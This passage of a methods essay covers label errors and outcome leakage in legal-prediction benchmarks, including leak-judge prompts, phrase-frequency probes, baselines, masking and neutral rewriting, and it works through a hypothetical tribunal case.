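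The safest approach is to store the detailed code and derive the win or loss from it in a separate column. Spangher and colleagues do this with their tribunal data, where the simplified label never overwrites the original.

### Who wins an appeal

On appeal, "win" can refer to the person who appealed or to the person who brought the original claim. Ms Doyle's dispute shows how the two come apart:

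| Ruling | Result for the appellant | Result for Ms Doyle's claim |
|---|---|---|
| She appeals and the court refuses the appeal | Loss | Loss |
| The employer appeals and the court refuses the appeal | Loss | Win |
| The employer appeals and the court rejects her claim | Win | Loss |
| She appeals and the court orders a rehearing | Win | Undecided |

Supreme Court datasets usually define outcomes from the appellant's perspective. The CORGIS Dataset Project defines the winning party by whether the petitioning party succeeded. In *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, the outcome is whether most justices voted to reverse the existing position. Both definitions are clear, but neither identifies who won the original dispute.

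A case with three levels of decision is even harder to label. Suppose an agency issues an order, an appeals court refuses to enforce it, and the Supreme Court reviews that refusal. Under the rules of the Supreme Court Database, the refusal counts as the appeals court having "reversed" the agency. If the Supreme Court disagrees with the appeals court, it reverses that reversal and the agency wins. A program that searches for "reversed" therefore has to identify which court's ruling the word describes.

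Even careful teams can mix up which outcome a label stands for. In two of the Stanford team's twelve legal areas, a label of 1 meant that the court had upheld the government's decision, but in the other ten it meant the opposite. One of the team's prompts had the labels reversed until someone corrected it.

Labels can also become outdated. Docket Navigator, a patent-litigation database, shows the original lower-court outcomes in its search results and doesn't count what happened on appeal, according to its help page *Party Outcome*. Those labels suit a benchmark about lower-court rulings, but not one about who finally won.

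The JUSTICE dataset shows why benchmark builders should compare their labels with known rates. The first party, normally the one who appealed, won 2,114 of the dataset's 2,384 cases, or 89%. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017) gives a reversal rate of 63% over the Court's previous 35 terms, and the rate since 1816 is about 40%. The higher rate in JUSTICE could come from wrong labels or from the selection of cases, since cleaning removed most of the 8,209 cases available from Oyez.

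Alsayed and colleagues found errors. In *Boggs v. Boggs* the recorded winner was "Boggs", and another case had a majority of 0 votes and a minority of 9. They corrected what they could from the Supreme Court Database, but left some unmatched cases unchanged. To balance the outcomes, they then made four reworded copies of each case that the second party had won, and duplicated every case with the parties' names swapped. A mislabelled case in the smaller group would therefore appear ten times. The paper doesn't mention keeping copies of a case together when choosing the test set, so a model could be trained on one version of a case and tested on another.

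Labels taken from an established database still need such checks. Harold Spaeth warns in his *Online Codebook* for the Supreme Court Database that error, "actual or debatable", is always possible, and he invites users to redefine the variables.

### Claims that the court rejected

Some labels record only the claims that succeeded. In a common version of the Strasbourg task, a model reads the facts and labels each article of the European Convention on Human Rights 1 if the Court found a violation and 0 if it did not. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel, 2022) points out that a 0 can mean either that the Court rejected the applicant's claim of a violation or that nobody raised the article.

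This matters because a model can score well by recognising the subject of a case. If the facts describe years of delay in a criminal trial, the applicant almost certainly relied on the right to a fair trial and not on the freedom to marry. A model can therefore predict the correct label for the freedom to marry without assessing who should win.

Valvoda and colleagues separated the two kinds of 0, rejected claims and unclaimed articles, and trained models to find violations and rejected claims. BERT had an F1 of 75.06 out of 100 for violations and 6.62 for rejected claims, while LEGAL-BERT had 74.85 and 10.09. Both models scored below random guessing on rejected claims, which achieved 11.12. The best-known comparison from the paper pairs 75.06 with 10.09, which the researchers attribute to one model in the text, although the scores come from two. The best models found unclaimed articles with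 an F1 above 95.

They then built a model that first estimates whether the applicant raised an article, and then whether such a claim would succeed. The probability of a rejection follows from the two estimates:

P(rejected) = P(claimed) × (1 − P(violation if claimed))

If an article has an 80% chance of appearing in the application and a 30% chance of succeeding if it does, there is a 24% chance of a violation, a 56% chance of a rejection, and a 20% chance that nobody raised the article. This approach increased the F1 for rejected claims to 24.01. The model uses the fact that claims are easy to guess, and Valvoda and colleagues don't attribute the gain to a better understanding of law.

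The models did worse on rejections even for two articles where rejections outnumbered violations in the training data, so a shortage of examples does not seem to explain the weak results. Valvoda and colleagues suspect that rejected claims have less in common with one another, since the Court often rejects a claim by explaining how it differs from earlier successful ones. These were small models from 2022, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the label is ambiguous whichever model is used.

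The source of the claims also matters, because a builder who works from a list of main claims will miss many of the rejections. One of the two datasets the team used listed only the main claims, and 29% of its test cases with a claim had at least one rejection. When the team extracted all the claims from the Court's database, the figure was 54%.

For most benchmarks, the remedy is to list every claim the party made, give the model that list, and label each claim as accepted or rejected. Valvoda and colleagues object to giving models the claims, because claims don't exist until a lawyer has worked on the case. This objection is good if the system is meant for someone who has not yet seen a lawyer, but weaker if it is meant for a lawyer preparing for a hearing, who already knows what her client has claimed.

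### Auditing the labels

When the Stanford team checked 60 cases by hand and found the invented facts, it also checked the labels. In one area, 19 of the 20 labels were right. In another, about 20% were wrong, mostly in the same direction, because the labelling process misread the procedural posture. It confused granted motions with denied ones, misidentified which side had made the motion, and mistook stays (orders that pause a case) for outcomes.

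The team then relabelled all 11,177 cases in one area, apparently the one with these errors, using five categories: 3,586 wins for the defendant, 2,982 mixed results, 2,071 cases in which the plaintiff's claim survived to continue, 1,494 wins for the plaintiff, and 1,042 procedural rulings. Comparing the old and new labels, the team found 1,139 false positives, meaning cases wrongly labelled positive, and 164 labels that pointed in the opposite direction, together 11.7% of the cases. That share is lower than the hand check suggested, but 20 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

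The final version counts a surviving claim as a positive result, so it does not test who wins the case in the end. It also drops mixed and procedural rulings, leaving 7,140 cases.

After the relabelling, AUC rose from 0.724 to 0.742 for the model based on word patterns and from 0.771 to 0.797 for the language model trained on the text. Label errors had lowered both scores, partly because some correct predictions were counted as wrong and partly because the models were trained on incorrect labels.

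For errors unrelated to the model's predictions, the effect on AUC is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the share of labelled wins that are not really wins, and *b* the share of labelled losses that are. Then:

measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

If 20 of the 50 labelled wins in a set of 100 cases are wrong, then *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0, and a true AUC of 0.83 would appear as 0.70. The Stanford team gives the same pair of numbers for the area with the posture errors.

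The actual improvement was much smaller. The relabelling found fewer errors than the hand check had implied, and the errors were probably not random. Systematic label errors can raise a model's score. For example, if a labelling program counts every stay as a win, and the extracted facts contain clues to a stay, a model can learn to repeat the program's mistake and be marked correct.

Errors in marking answers have the same effect as errors in the labels. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports that an earlier release of the benchmark marked answers as wrong if they contained accents, as many Czech words do. This understated accuracy on one Czech task by up to 90 percentage points. The benchmark also had inflated scores because many of the court documents contained the label that the model had to supply.

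Leakage and label errors can also hide each other. A leaked sentence reveals what the court decided, so a model that relies on it is marked wrong wherever the label is wrong. Correcting the labels then raises the score partly because the model gets credit for using the leak. Spangher and colleagues attribute their improvement to real signal that bad labels had hidden, but some of it could come from leakage that survived their filters. Benchmark builders should therefore correct the labels before measuring how much the facts reveal about the outcome.

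## Testing whether the facts still reveal the result

Once the labels are reliable, a benchmark builder can test whether the extracted facts still reveal them. She should first have someone read individual texts to find the obvious leaks, then look for patterns across the whole dataset that no reader would notice. These tests can find leaks, but they can't prove that none remain.

### Asking a leak judge to name the winner

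A leak judge is a person or language model that reads only the extracted facts and tries to name the winner. Spangher and colleagues used a separate call to a 70-billion-parameter language model as their leak judge while revising their extraction prompt, and it eventually reported no genuine leaks.

A correct guess doesn't prove a leak, because strong facts also predict the result. Suppose a manager dismissed an employee by text message an hour after stock went missing, without asking her anything. Anyone who knows employment law would expect her to win an unfair dismissal claim. She knew those facts long before the hearing, so a guess based on them isn't evidence of leakage. If a benchmark builder deleted every fact that helped someone guess correctly, nobody could predict the remaining cases.

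The judge therefore has to quote the words that give the result away, so that the builder can check whether they could have existed without a ruling. For a benchmark that simulates forecasting, the prompt might read:

> The text below describes the facts of a tribunal claim. Say whether the claimant won, lost or had some other result, and how confident you are. Then copy out any words that state what the tribunal decided, or that only someone who knew its decision would have written. Strong evidence for one side does not count. If there are no such words, reply "No giveaway", even if you feel sure who won.

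For a rule-application benchmark, the prompt should target words that state or imply the result or answer the legal test, and allow plain findings of fact.

Asking the judge for quotations won't catch every leak, because some leaks come from what the facts omit. For example, the judge can't quote the grievance that a tribunal left out of Ms Doyle's facts. If the judge often names the winner correctly but finds no giveaway to quote, the builder can't tell from this test whether the facts strongly favour one side or the selection of facts is leaking the result.

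Finding no leaks is also weak evidence if the judge read only a few texts. If a share *p* of the texts leak and the judge catches every leak it reads, the chance of finding none in *n* texts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is below 5% when *p* is above roughly 3/*n*. Finding none in 100 texts therefore rules out only leak rates above about 3%, so a benchmark of 10,000 items could still contain about 300 leaks, or more if the judge misses some.

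The Stanford result has another weakness. The team kept revising the prompt until the judge found no leaks, so the revisions may have removed only the kinds of leak that this judge detects. A builder who works this way should run a final test with a different judge, on texts not used in the revisions.

### Counting words across the whole dataset

After the leak judge reported no leaks, Spangher and colleagues found more by training a much simpler classifier on TF-IDF features, which count the words and short phrases in each text and give less weight to those that are common across texts. The classifier learned which words and phrases went with each outcome. In one part of the corpus, these included stock statements about sending a case back for a new decision. In another, they included settlement language and standard wording from the "prayer for relief", the part of a complaint that lists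 what the plaintiff wants. The team then changed the extraction prompt and the filter to remove this wording.

The leak judge missed these phrases because it read one text at a time. Suppose the sentence "The claimant seeks compensation and interest" appears in the facts of 90 out of 1,000 wins and 30 out of 1,000 losses. It looks harmless in any single text, but 75% of the texts that contain it are wins. A classifier can learn this from the counts, and so can the model that the benchmark tests.

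A builder can use the classifier to find phrases that may reveal the outcome. She trains it on part of the data, checks its score on the rest, prints the phrases with the largest weights for each outcome and reads a sample of texts containing each phrase. Some leaks are obvious at this point. In a set of registration applications, for example, the Stanford team found an annotation about the filing's legal basis that appeared only in applications with the negative outcome.

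A person has to judge most phrases, because ordinary facts also predict results. "Gross misconduct" may be associated with losses simply because tribunals often uphold dismissals for gross misconduct. Stock wording isn't always a leak either. In the Stanford corpus, one remand phrase appeared in 96% of won cases and 96% of lost cases, so its presence was almost useless for predicting the result. Removing all the remand language lowered AUC by at most 0.017.

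An even simpler check is to search the input for label names. Ovcharov wrote a program that searches the first 1,500 characters of each document and returns the longest label name it finds, or the most common label if it finds none. On a Dutch task where the goal is to predict the type of document, the program was right 96% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the most common answer. On the benchmark's French task, where the goal is to predict the outcome of a case from its facts section, it scored 32%, the same as always giving the most common outcome. This suggests that the facts sections rarely name the outcome near the beginning. The program doesn't check for outcomes that are stated after the first 1,500 characters or implied anywhere in the text.

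### Predicting the result without reading the facts

A model may also score well by using information that has little to do with the facts of the dispute, such as which court heard it. To find out how much this information is worth, the builder can train a classifier on it alone. Spangher and colleagues obtained these results for their American cases:

| What the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
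| Length of the facts, number of paragraphs or number of digits | Below 0.556 each |
| Court | 0.556 |
| Procedural posture | About 0.61 |
| Text of the facts | 0.72–0.78 |
| Text of the facts, with shuffled labels | 0.50 |

Length and court explain little here, but in the team's corpus of public comments on proposed regulations, comment length alone gave an AUC of 0.595. The models that read the comments did no better, scoring from 0.588 to 0.595. Without the length baseline, a reader might have taken 0.59 as modest evidence that the models could recognise a persuasive comment.

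The person who decides can matter even more. For patent applications, the team measured each examiner's leniency as the share of the examiner's other applications that succeeded. If an examiner handled *n* applications and granted *S* of them, the leniency score for an application with result *y* (1 if granted, 0 if not) is:

leniency = (*S* − *y*) / (*n* − 1)

Subtracting *y* keeps the application's own result out of the score. Leniency alone gave an AUC of 0.681, compared with 0.654 to 0.658 for simple models that used the text.

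Judges may have a similar effect in employment tribunals. *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction* (Steffek, 2026) describes a model that used the type of decision and the judges' past patterns. Its F1 score was 65.21 out of 100, 5.1 points above the best alternative. Because the model used both kinds of information, the gain doesn't show how much the judge's identity contributed. A benchmark that claims to test reasoning from facts should report how well a model predicts outcomes from the judge's name alone.

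Baseline scores shouldn't be subtracted from the text score, because the text and the baseline may predict the same cases. It is better to compare wins and losses within groups. When the Stanford team scored word patterns separately within each type of ruling, AUC fell by only 0.018 and 0.008 in two parts of the corpus, so most of what the word patterns predicted did not depend on the type of ruling.

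The shuffled-label test instead checks for faults in the procedure, such as a program that passes test labels to the classifier. The researcher assigns the outcomes to the texts at random and repeats the whole experiment. A score clearly above 0.5 would point to a fault, so the Stanford score of 0.50 is reassuring. But the test can't detect outcome leakage, even in a dataset with the verdict printed in every text, because shuffling also breaks the link between a leaking sentence and the result.

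### Predicting the result from tone

A tone-only probe tests whether judges word the facts to suit the ruling. It predicts the result from how a text describes events, without using the events themselves. A benchmark builder could have a language model rate each text for doubt, approval and certainty, then train a classifier on the ratings alone.

Spangher and colleagues report AUCs of 0.627, 0.603 and 0.551 for framing alone in three parts of their corpus. The earlier comparison by type of ruling showed that framing was most revealing in trial opinions. In all three parts, framing predicted the result less well than a language model's ratings of the facts on written criteria, and the model trained on the full text predicted it best.

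The team subtracts the tone score from the full model's score and treats the remainder as signal that framing can't explain. This is too generous, because a judge can choose facts that favour the winner and describe them in a neutral tone, as with the three interviews in Ms Doyle's case. The tone probe would miss that leak, so the team would count it as legitimate signal.

The probe can also overstate the leak. A judge may write severely about an employer who falsified records because the conduct was bad, whatever the ruling, so some of the 0.627 may reflect the facts themselves. The tone scores are useful for comparing parts of a corpus and suggest which parts most need rewording, but they don't measure the total leak.

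### Whether a model uses the answer it is given

Finding an answer in the input doesn't show that a model relies on it. To test this, Ovcharov masked the label names in the documents and ran the same nine models on them again. The models had to name the type of court or document, not the winner, so the effects may differ in size for outcome prediction. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

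| Task | Label search, before and after masking | Median change in model accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch document type | 96.5 → 51.2 | −15.6 | −47.5 to −0.1 |
| French court type | 83.9 → 33.2 | −1.1 | −6.7 to 0.0 |
| Polish document type | 66.5 → 33.2 | −8.3 | −11.6 to +1.2 |
| Lithuanian court type | 48.8 → 25.1 | −14.8 | −27.2 to +0.9 |

The label search solved most of the French task, but masking hardly affected the typical model, which could evidently recognise the court from other parts of the document. On the Dutch task, masking lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 99.8% to 52.3%, close to chance for two answers, but lowered Claude Sonnet 5's by only 0.1 points. The effect of a leak therefore depends on the model as well as the text, so a builder should run this test on several models, including strong ones.

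A model can score well after masking without using legitimate information. In the Dutch task, the mask left in place the name of the Procurator General's office, which issues all the documents of one type, so the models that still did well could rely on that name. Ovcharov therefore treats accuracy after masking as an upper bound on what a task measures beyond looking up a name.

Masking can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to leakage. On the Lithuanian task, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote several lines instead of one word for 89 documents before masking and 226 after. The scoring program reads only the first line, so part of the model's 18.7-point loss came from the format of its answers. Anyone who runs such a test should count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

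### The experiments on tribunal claims

Watson and colleagues applied several of these ideas to legal outcomes, using 33,158 claims from 13,253 employment tribunal judgments. They trained models on 32,030 claims labelled by a language model and tested them on the 1,128 claims labelled by an expert. They kept all claims from the same judgment together, in either the training set or the test set. The models received the same text as the two students who flagged leaks.

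The best model, a linear classifier that used the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases, reached a macro-F1 of 0.623. The language model DeepSeek scored 0.47 without examples and 0.54 with five.

The team then compared scores on the 289 test claims that annotators had flagged for leakage with scores on the other 839. The difference is the leakage gap:

leakage gap = macro-F1 on flagged claims − macro-F1 on clean claims

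Watson and colleagues report that all but one of the standard classifiers did substantially better on the flagged claims. The scores appear only in a chart, and the text gives a figure only for the exception, a model that used single words and had a gap of −0.01. They suggest that single words can't capture giveaway phrases such as "judgment for claimant".

If the models use leaked results, the gap should be positive, but a positive gap can also arise without leakage because flagged and clean claims may differ in other ways. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of wins and 80% of losses in both groups. On 50 wins and 50 losses, its macro-F1 is 0.80. On 10 wins and 90 losses, it is only 0.66, because the model predicts 8 wins correctly and 18 falsely. If the flagged claims had the first mix and the clean claims the second, the gap would be 0.14 without any leakage. The team could check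 this by comparing flagged and clean claims with the same mix of outcomes and the same type of claim.

The samples are also small. If a model is right about 60% of the time, the difference in accuracy between groups of 289 and 839 claims has a margin of error of roughly 6.5 percentage points. The real margin is probably wider, because claims from the same judgment share a summary.

To find out which words the best model used, the team had DeepSeek sort the 5,000 phrases into explicit leaks, implicit leaks and harmless phrases, without showing it their weights or the outcomes. It marked 200 phrases, or 4%, as leaking. Large weights were more common among these than among the rest. For example, "unauthorised deduction from" strongly predicted a win, and "claimant failed to" predicted a loss.

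Three experiments then measured how much the 200 phrases mattered. Macro-F1 is out of 100 here.

| Version of the model | Macro-F1 | Change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.27 | – | How well does the model do on the original text? |
| Only the 200 marked phrases | 56.07 | −6.20 | Are these phrases enough to make good predictions? |
| Trained on all phrases, with the 200 masked in the test | 60.85 | −1.42 | Does the trained model depend on them? |
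| The 200 masked before training | 61.62 | −0.65 | Can a newly trained model do without them? |

Always predicting a loss would give a macro-F1 of about 22 on the dataset's overall mix of outcomes. With only the 200 phrases, the small model closed about 85% of the gap between that baseline and the full model. Yet removing the phrases lowered the trained model's score by only 1.42 points, and retraining recovered 0.77 of those points.

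These results are compatible because the texts repeat the same information. If Ms Doyle "failed to establish" a point in one sentence and the tribunal "did not accept" her evidence in the next, either sentence is enough to suggest that she lost, so deleting one changes little.

Watson and colleagues conclude that models exploit shortcuts when available but can still extract "genuine legal signals" without them. Steffek, a co-author, goes further in his slides, saying that "shortcut learning can be remedied". The experiments don't establish this, and the first problem is the list of phrases.

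### Whether the marked phrases are leaks

A law professor and a law PhD candidate checked a sample of 30 phrases, ten from each of DeepSeek's three categories. After Watson and colleagues merged the explicit and implicit leaks into one category, the two reviewers agreed on 73% of the phrases. DeepSeek's labels matched the PhD candidate's on 67% and the professor's on 53%.

DeepSeek had marked 20 of the 30 phrases as leaking, so a reviewer who called every phrase a leak without reading it would have agreed with DeepSeek 67% of the time. The PhD candidate agreed no more often than that, and the professor agreed less often. The sample is small (the professor's figure has a margin of error of about 18 points), but the results give little reason to trust the list.

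The team replies that for the experiments, the list needs to cover most of the strong giveaways but doesn't have to be precise. However, the sample is even weaker evidence of coverage than of precision, because it included only ten of the 4,800 phrases that DeepSeek had called harmless. If just one of those ten was really a leak, there could be about 480 leaks among the 4,800, over twice as many as on the list.

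One difficulty is that a three-word phrase is often too short to show whether it leaks the outcome. The paper gives "was unfairly dismissed" as an example of a leak. That phrase reveals the result in "the tribunal found that she was unfairly dismissed", but not in "she claimed that she was unfairly dismissed".

"Unauthorised deduction from" is a clearer example of a phrase that may not leak the result at all. Workers bring claims for unauthorised deduction from wages when an employer underpays them, and the name can appear in the claim description that every model receives. If such claims succeed more often than others, the phrase will predict a win for a legitimate reason that the worker's lawyer would also know. The 56.07 therefore measures some mixture of leaked results and differences between types of claim.

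The data needed to separate the two already exists, because the expert who labelled the test claims also put each one into a category, such as unfair dismissal, discrimination or money owed. A classifier given only the category would provide a baseline, and testing the 200 phrases within each category would show what they add. Another useful control would be a model trained on 200 phrases of similar frequency that nobody suspects of revealing the outcome. If it also scored about 56, the result for the marked phrases would be weak evidence of leakage.

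The small drop after retraining could mean that the summaries leak little, or that they leak plenty through words the mask left in place. Removing "claimant failed to" leaves "she did not show" and "the tribunal was not persuaded" in the text, and it can't undo the selection of facts. Spangher and colleagues found that such information can persist. After they removed the phrase that identifies plaintiffs without lawyers, a classifier could still pick out those plaintiffs from the facts with an AUC of 0.83.

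The 61.62 is therefore best treated as an upper bound on how well this model would do on clean summaries. The true figure could be close to it or far below. The three experiments also used only the phrase-based model, so they provide little evidence about large language models, which can recognize paraphrases that did not appear in their training data.

The differences of 1.42 and 0.65 may also be partly noise, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. If they were differences in plain accuracy, they would correspond to about 16 and 7 of the 1,128 claims. The right check is a paired test, which compares two versions only on the items where they disagree. Ovcharov used one to compare models. On a Czech task with 666 documents, Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 36 that Llama 3.3 got wrong, and wrong on 20 that Llama got right. This 2.4-point lead was not statistically significant after he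 corrected for the number of comparisons. The same test would show whether masking 200 phrases had any reliable effect on the tribunal predictions.

Separate scores for wins, losses and other outcomes would also help, because an average can hide a large change. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, masked the names of people, places and organisations in 2,554 factual claims and had a language model judge from memory whether each claim was true. They were testing for memorised answers rather than leakage in the input, but averages can mislead in both cases. Accuracy fell only from 0.710 to 0.678, but the share of true claims that the model recognised fell from 0.421 to 0.131, while it rejected more of the false ones. Its accuracy after masking was almost exactly what it would have got by calling every claim false. Macro-F1 showed the change much more clearly, falling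 from 0.640 to 0.502. Watson and colleagues do use macro-F1, but separate scores would show whether masking hurt one outcome in particular.

### Comparing models with people who read the same text

A human baseline on matched input measures how well trained readers can predict the result from exactly the text that the models receive. If these readers do little better than guessing but a model does very well, the model may be using wording or other patterns that have nothing to do with legal judgement.

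The two tribunal studies seem to have opposite results. In *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, two law PhD candidates specialising in employment law predicted the outcomes of 1,371 cases with an average F1 of 0.672, compared with 0.564 for the best model, a version of T5 trained on the dataset. Two years later, Watson and colleagues reported a macro-F1 of about 0.51 for two law PhD students and 0.623 for their best model. Even the model that used only the 200 marked phrases did better than the students.

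But the scores use different metrics. Unlike macro-F1, the 2024 score weights each outcome by how common it is. The tasks differ too, since the older one has whole cases and four labels, and the newer one has single claims and three labels. The 2024 paper also gives results with full and partial wins merged, which leaves the same three labels as in 2026. Averaging its published scores for the three outcomes gives the macro-F1 in the last column:

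| Predictor in 2024 | Weighted F1, three labels | Macro-F1, three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Law PhD candidates | 0.810 | 0.54 |
| T5 | 0.713 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 with five similar cases | 0.697 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 with two similar cases | 0.663 | 0.48 |

The experts' clear lead over GPT-3.5 disappears on macro-F1 because the label "other" counts for a third of the score, although only 11 of the 1,371 cases had it. The experts identified none of these 11. GPT-3.5 identified five, but also wrongly applied the label to about 30 others. Steffek summarises the 2024 results as showing that AI beats humans on complex cases, meaning partial wins and "other", but for "other" that conclusion is based on the five cases GPT-3.5 identified.

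The people in the two studies therefore did about equally well on the same metric, scoring 0.54 and 0.51. The change is mostly in the models' scores, and it has several possible causes. The 2026 team had 32,030 training claims, compared with 11,838 training cases in the 2024 study. Its "other" category was also much larger, at 11.7% of the dataset compared with 0.8% of the 2024 test set, so a model had far more examples of such claims to learn from. The students had no training examples and little time for each claim. Leakage may also have helped the models, but the comparison with people can't show how much.

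Human readers can also use leaks, so their score isn't a leak-free standard. The 2024 paper acknowledges that its experts may have picked up on judges' wording. In the newer study, students who noticed an explicit statement of the result should have got that claim right almost every time. Their overall score of 0.51 is surprisingly low if a quarter of the claims stated their results. Either the students did badly on the rest, or many of the flagged passages were only hints or referred to another claim. Publishing the students' scores separately for flagged and clean claims would help settle this.

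People's predictions are also uncertain. The two experts in 2024 had a Cohen's kappa of 0.421, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A benchmark builder should report each person's score as well as the average, since a model could score higher than one expert and lower than the other.

Asking people how confident they are makes the comparison more informative. The 2024 experts marked cases as low-confidence when the text gave too little information or the case was complex. On these cases, their weighted F1 with the original four labels fell from 0.672 to 0.448, while T5's fell from 0.564 to 0.480, slightly above theirs. T5 may have learned which kinds of claim usually fail, or it may have picked up traces of the result in the wording. Cases that a model predicts well but experts say contain too little information are good candidates for a closer reading by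 the leak judge.

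## Masking, rewriting and discarding leaking text

A benchmark builder who finds a leak can edit the text, drop the case, or keep the text and train a model to ignore the leak. The table shows each repair applied to one sentence from Ms Doyle's case: "She failed to establish that anyone else held a key."

| Repair | What the model receives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the revealing words | "She ____ that anyone else held a key." | Hides the finding, and the gap may itself be a clue |
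| Delete the sentence | Nothing about the key | Loses a relevant fact |
| Rewrite it neutrally | "There is no evidence that anyone else held a key." | The rewriter may change the facts |
| Drop the case | Nothing | The benchmark covers fewer kinds of case |
| Train a model to ignore such phrases | The original sentence | Repairs only that model |

### Masking words and numbers

Masking works best when the answer has a fixed name, but the builder still has to find every form of that name. *Predicting the Law Area and Decisions of French Supreme Court Cases* (2017) tried to hide each ruling by removing the word for it. The 20 features that best predicted the ruling still included noun and verb forms of the word, such as "cassation" and "casser", so the paper removed those too.

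Ovcharov listed the inflected forms of the label names in advance, masked six to ten words per document on average, and checked the result with his label search before testing any model. Masking also changed which model came first on two tasks. Qwen3 235B had led on a French task and Mistral Large 3 on a Lithuanian one, but their scores fell by 11.8 and 10.0 points after masking, and Claude Sonnet 5 overtook them on those tasks.

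Numbers can also give away an answer. In statute prediction, a model reads a description of a case and names the laws that apply to it. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, used two popular datasets for this task. ILSI contains about 66,000 Indian cases, and the answers are sections of the Indian Penal Code. ECtHR_B contains 11,000 Strasbourg cases, and the answers are the articles of the Convention that the State allegedly violated. The team inspected some random cases and found answers printed in the input:

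| Dataset | What the input mentions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ILSI | A police report under sections 498A, 506B and 324 | 406, **498A**, **324** |
| ILSI | An arrest under "Sections 302/34 and 452" | **452**, **302**, **34** |
| ECtHR_B | A national court's remarks on Articles 14 and 8 | **14**, 3, **8** |

The paper gives no count of affected cases. It argues that a real case description would never contain section numbers before reaching a court, but the first example shows police naming them at the start, so these numbers are not always outcome leakage in the sense used here. They still spoil the task, because a model can copy "498A" without connecting the facts to the law.

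Pawar and colleagues masked every number in both datasets. Lawyers cite sections in so many ways that a program that searched only for section numbers would miss some. Masking all digits avoids that problem, although it leaves numbers written as words unmasked and may leave the "A" in "498A".

The paper doesn't report how its models score on unmasked text, so readers can't tell how much the leak raises scores. With masking, the better of Pawar and colleagues' methods had a macro-F1 of 0.355 on ILSI and 0.763 on ECtHR_B. The best earlier systems had reached 0.389 and 0.781, but they were different models, and the team could not tell whether those systems had dealt with the leak. A fairer test would run one model on three versions of the text: the original, one with only the recognisable section numbers masked, and one with all numbers masked. The drop in score from the first version to the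 second would roughly measure the leak's effect, and the further drop to the third would mostly measure the loss of other information.

The team says that dates and sums of money rarely matter in choosing a statute. That is plausible for theft or forgery, but one of the paper's examples is a Strasbourg detention case in which six men shared a cell of 8.7 square metres. Without the cell's size, a reader can't tell how cramped they were, which bears on whether their treatment was degrading. Losing dates and numbers would do more harm in outcome prediction, because a claim can fail if it was made too late, and Mr Shaw's redundancy payment depended on his age, service and pay.

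Which numbers to mask depends on what the model has to predict. Spangher and colleagues removed case numbers, filing and decision dates, years and stray whole numbers from their tribunal data, where the model predicts who won, but kept references to statutes. In their court corpus, removing years had little effect on performance, changing AUC by at most 0.004.

A placeholder that replaces masked text can itself leak the outcome. Suppose a benchmark builder masks phrases like "failed to establish", and the placeholder appears in 400 of 1,000 losses and 100 of 1,000 wins. Then 80% of the texts that contain it are losses. The builder should count placeholders by outcome and, if the counts differ, either delete the phrases without a placeholder or add placeholders in harmless places.

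Masking can also remove legitimate facts. Watson and colleagues masked 200 phrases, including "sought to amend", although a claimant normally asks to amend her claim before the ruling.

### Deleting sentences

Deletion is safest for text that was never part of the judgment. Ovcharov's Lithuanian documents had a header from the court's web portal that showed the type and subject of the case. Removing it cut the number of documents with this leak from 1,000 to 58 and lowered the label search's accuracy on court type from 75% to 49%.

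Deleting the judge's own sentences is riskier. *Discovering Significant Topics from Legal Decisions with Selective Inference* (2024) follows the usual practice of deleting sections and phrases that reveal the outcome, but says this may not remove all information about it. Deletion can even add information about the outcome. A judge may report and reject a party's account in one sentence, for example "We did not accept her evidence that she had reported a faulty scanner." If that sentence is the only mention of her account, deleting it removes her side of the dispute. When this happens in many cases, a model can learn that the party with the shorter account usually loses.

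### One passage, rewritten twice

Rewriting can remove the judge's verdict on a piece of evidence and keep the evidence. Suppose that Ms Doyle's decision contains this passage:

> The claimant said that she told Mr Reed about a faulty scanner on 3 March. We did not accept that evidence, and find that she made no report. Mr Reed was a careful and consistent witness. Stock went missing on 9 March. It is not in dispute that he interviewed three colleagues and gave the claimant their statements five days before the disciplinary hearing. She failed to establish that anyone else held a key.

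The rejected evidence, the praise for Mr Reed and the words "failed to establish" all suggest that she lost. For a forecasting benchmark, a rewriter might turn the findings into allegations:

> Ms Doyle says she told Mr Reed about a faulty scanner on 3 March. The employer says she made no report. Stock went missing on 9 March. The employer says Mr Reed interviewed three colleagues and gave Ms Doyle their statements five days before the disciplinary hearing. Ms Doyle says someone else held a key, which the employer denies.

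This version no longer shows whom the tribunal believed, but the rewriter balanced the two accounts partly by inventing details. The original doesn't record what the employer said about the keys or whether it denied the report about the scanner. The rewrite also makes the interviews look disputed, though both sides agreed about them. A better version would state agreed facts plainly and give a party's reply only where the decision records one.

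For a rule-application benchmark, the rewriter might produce a neutral chronology:

> Ms Doyle did not report a faulty scanner before 9 March, when stock went missing. Mr Reed interviewed three colleagues and gave Ms Doyle their statements five days before the disciplinary hearing. There is no evidence that anyone else held a key.

The chronology keeps the findings and omits the praise for the witness, as a rule-application task requires. In a forecasting benchmark, it would be a serious leak because it resolves the scanner dispute against Ms Doyle and leaves out her account.

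Both rewrites also keep the judge's selection of facts, so the grievance that the judge left out is still missing.

### Evidence on neutral rewriting

No published study appears to have measured how neutral rewriting changes leakage in legal facts. In the closest work, *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) had OpenAI's o1 rewrite 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. Each rewrite had three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side. They told o1 to change the names, make both sides equally strong and not hint at who had won.

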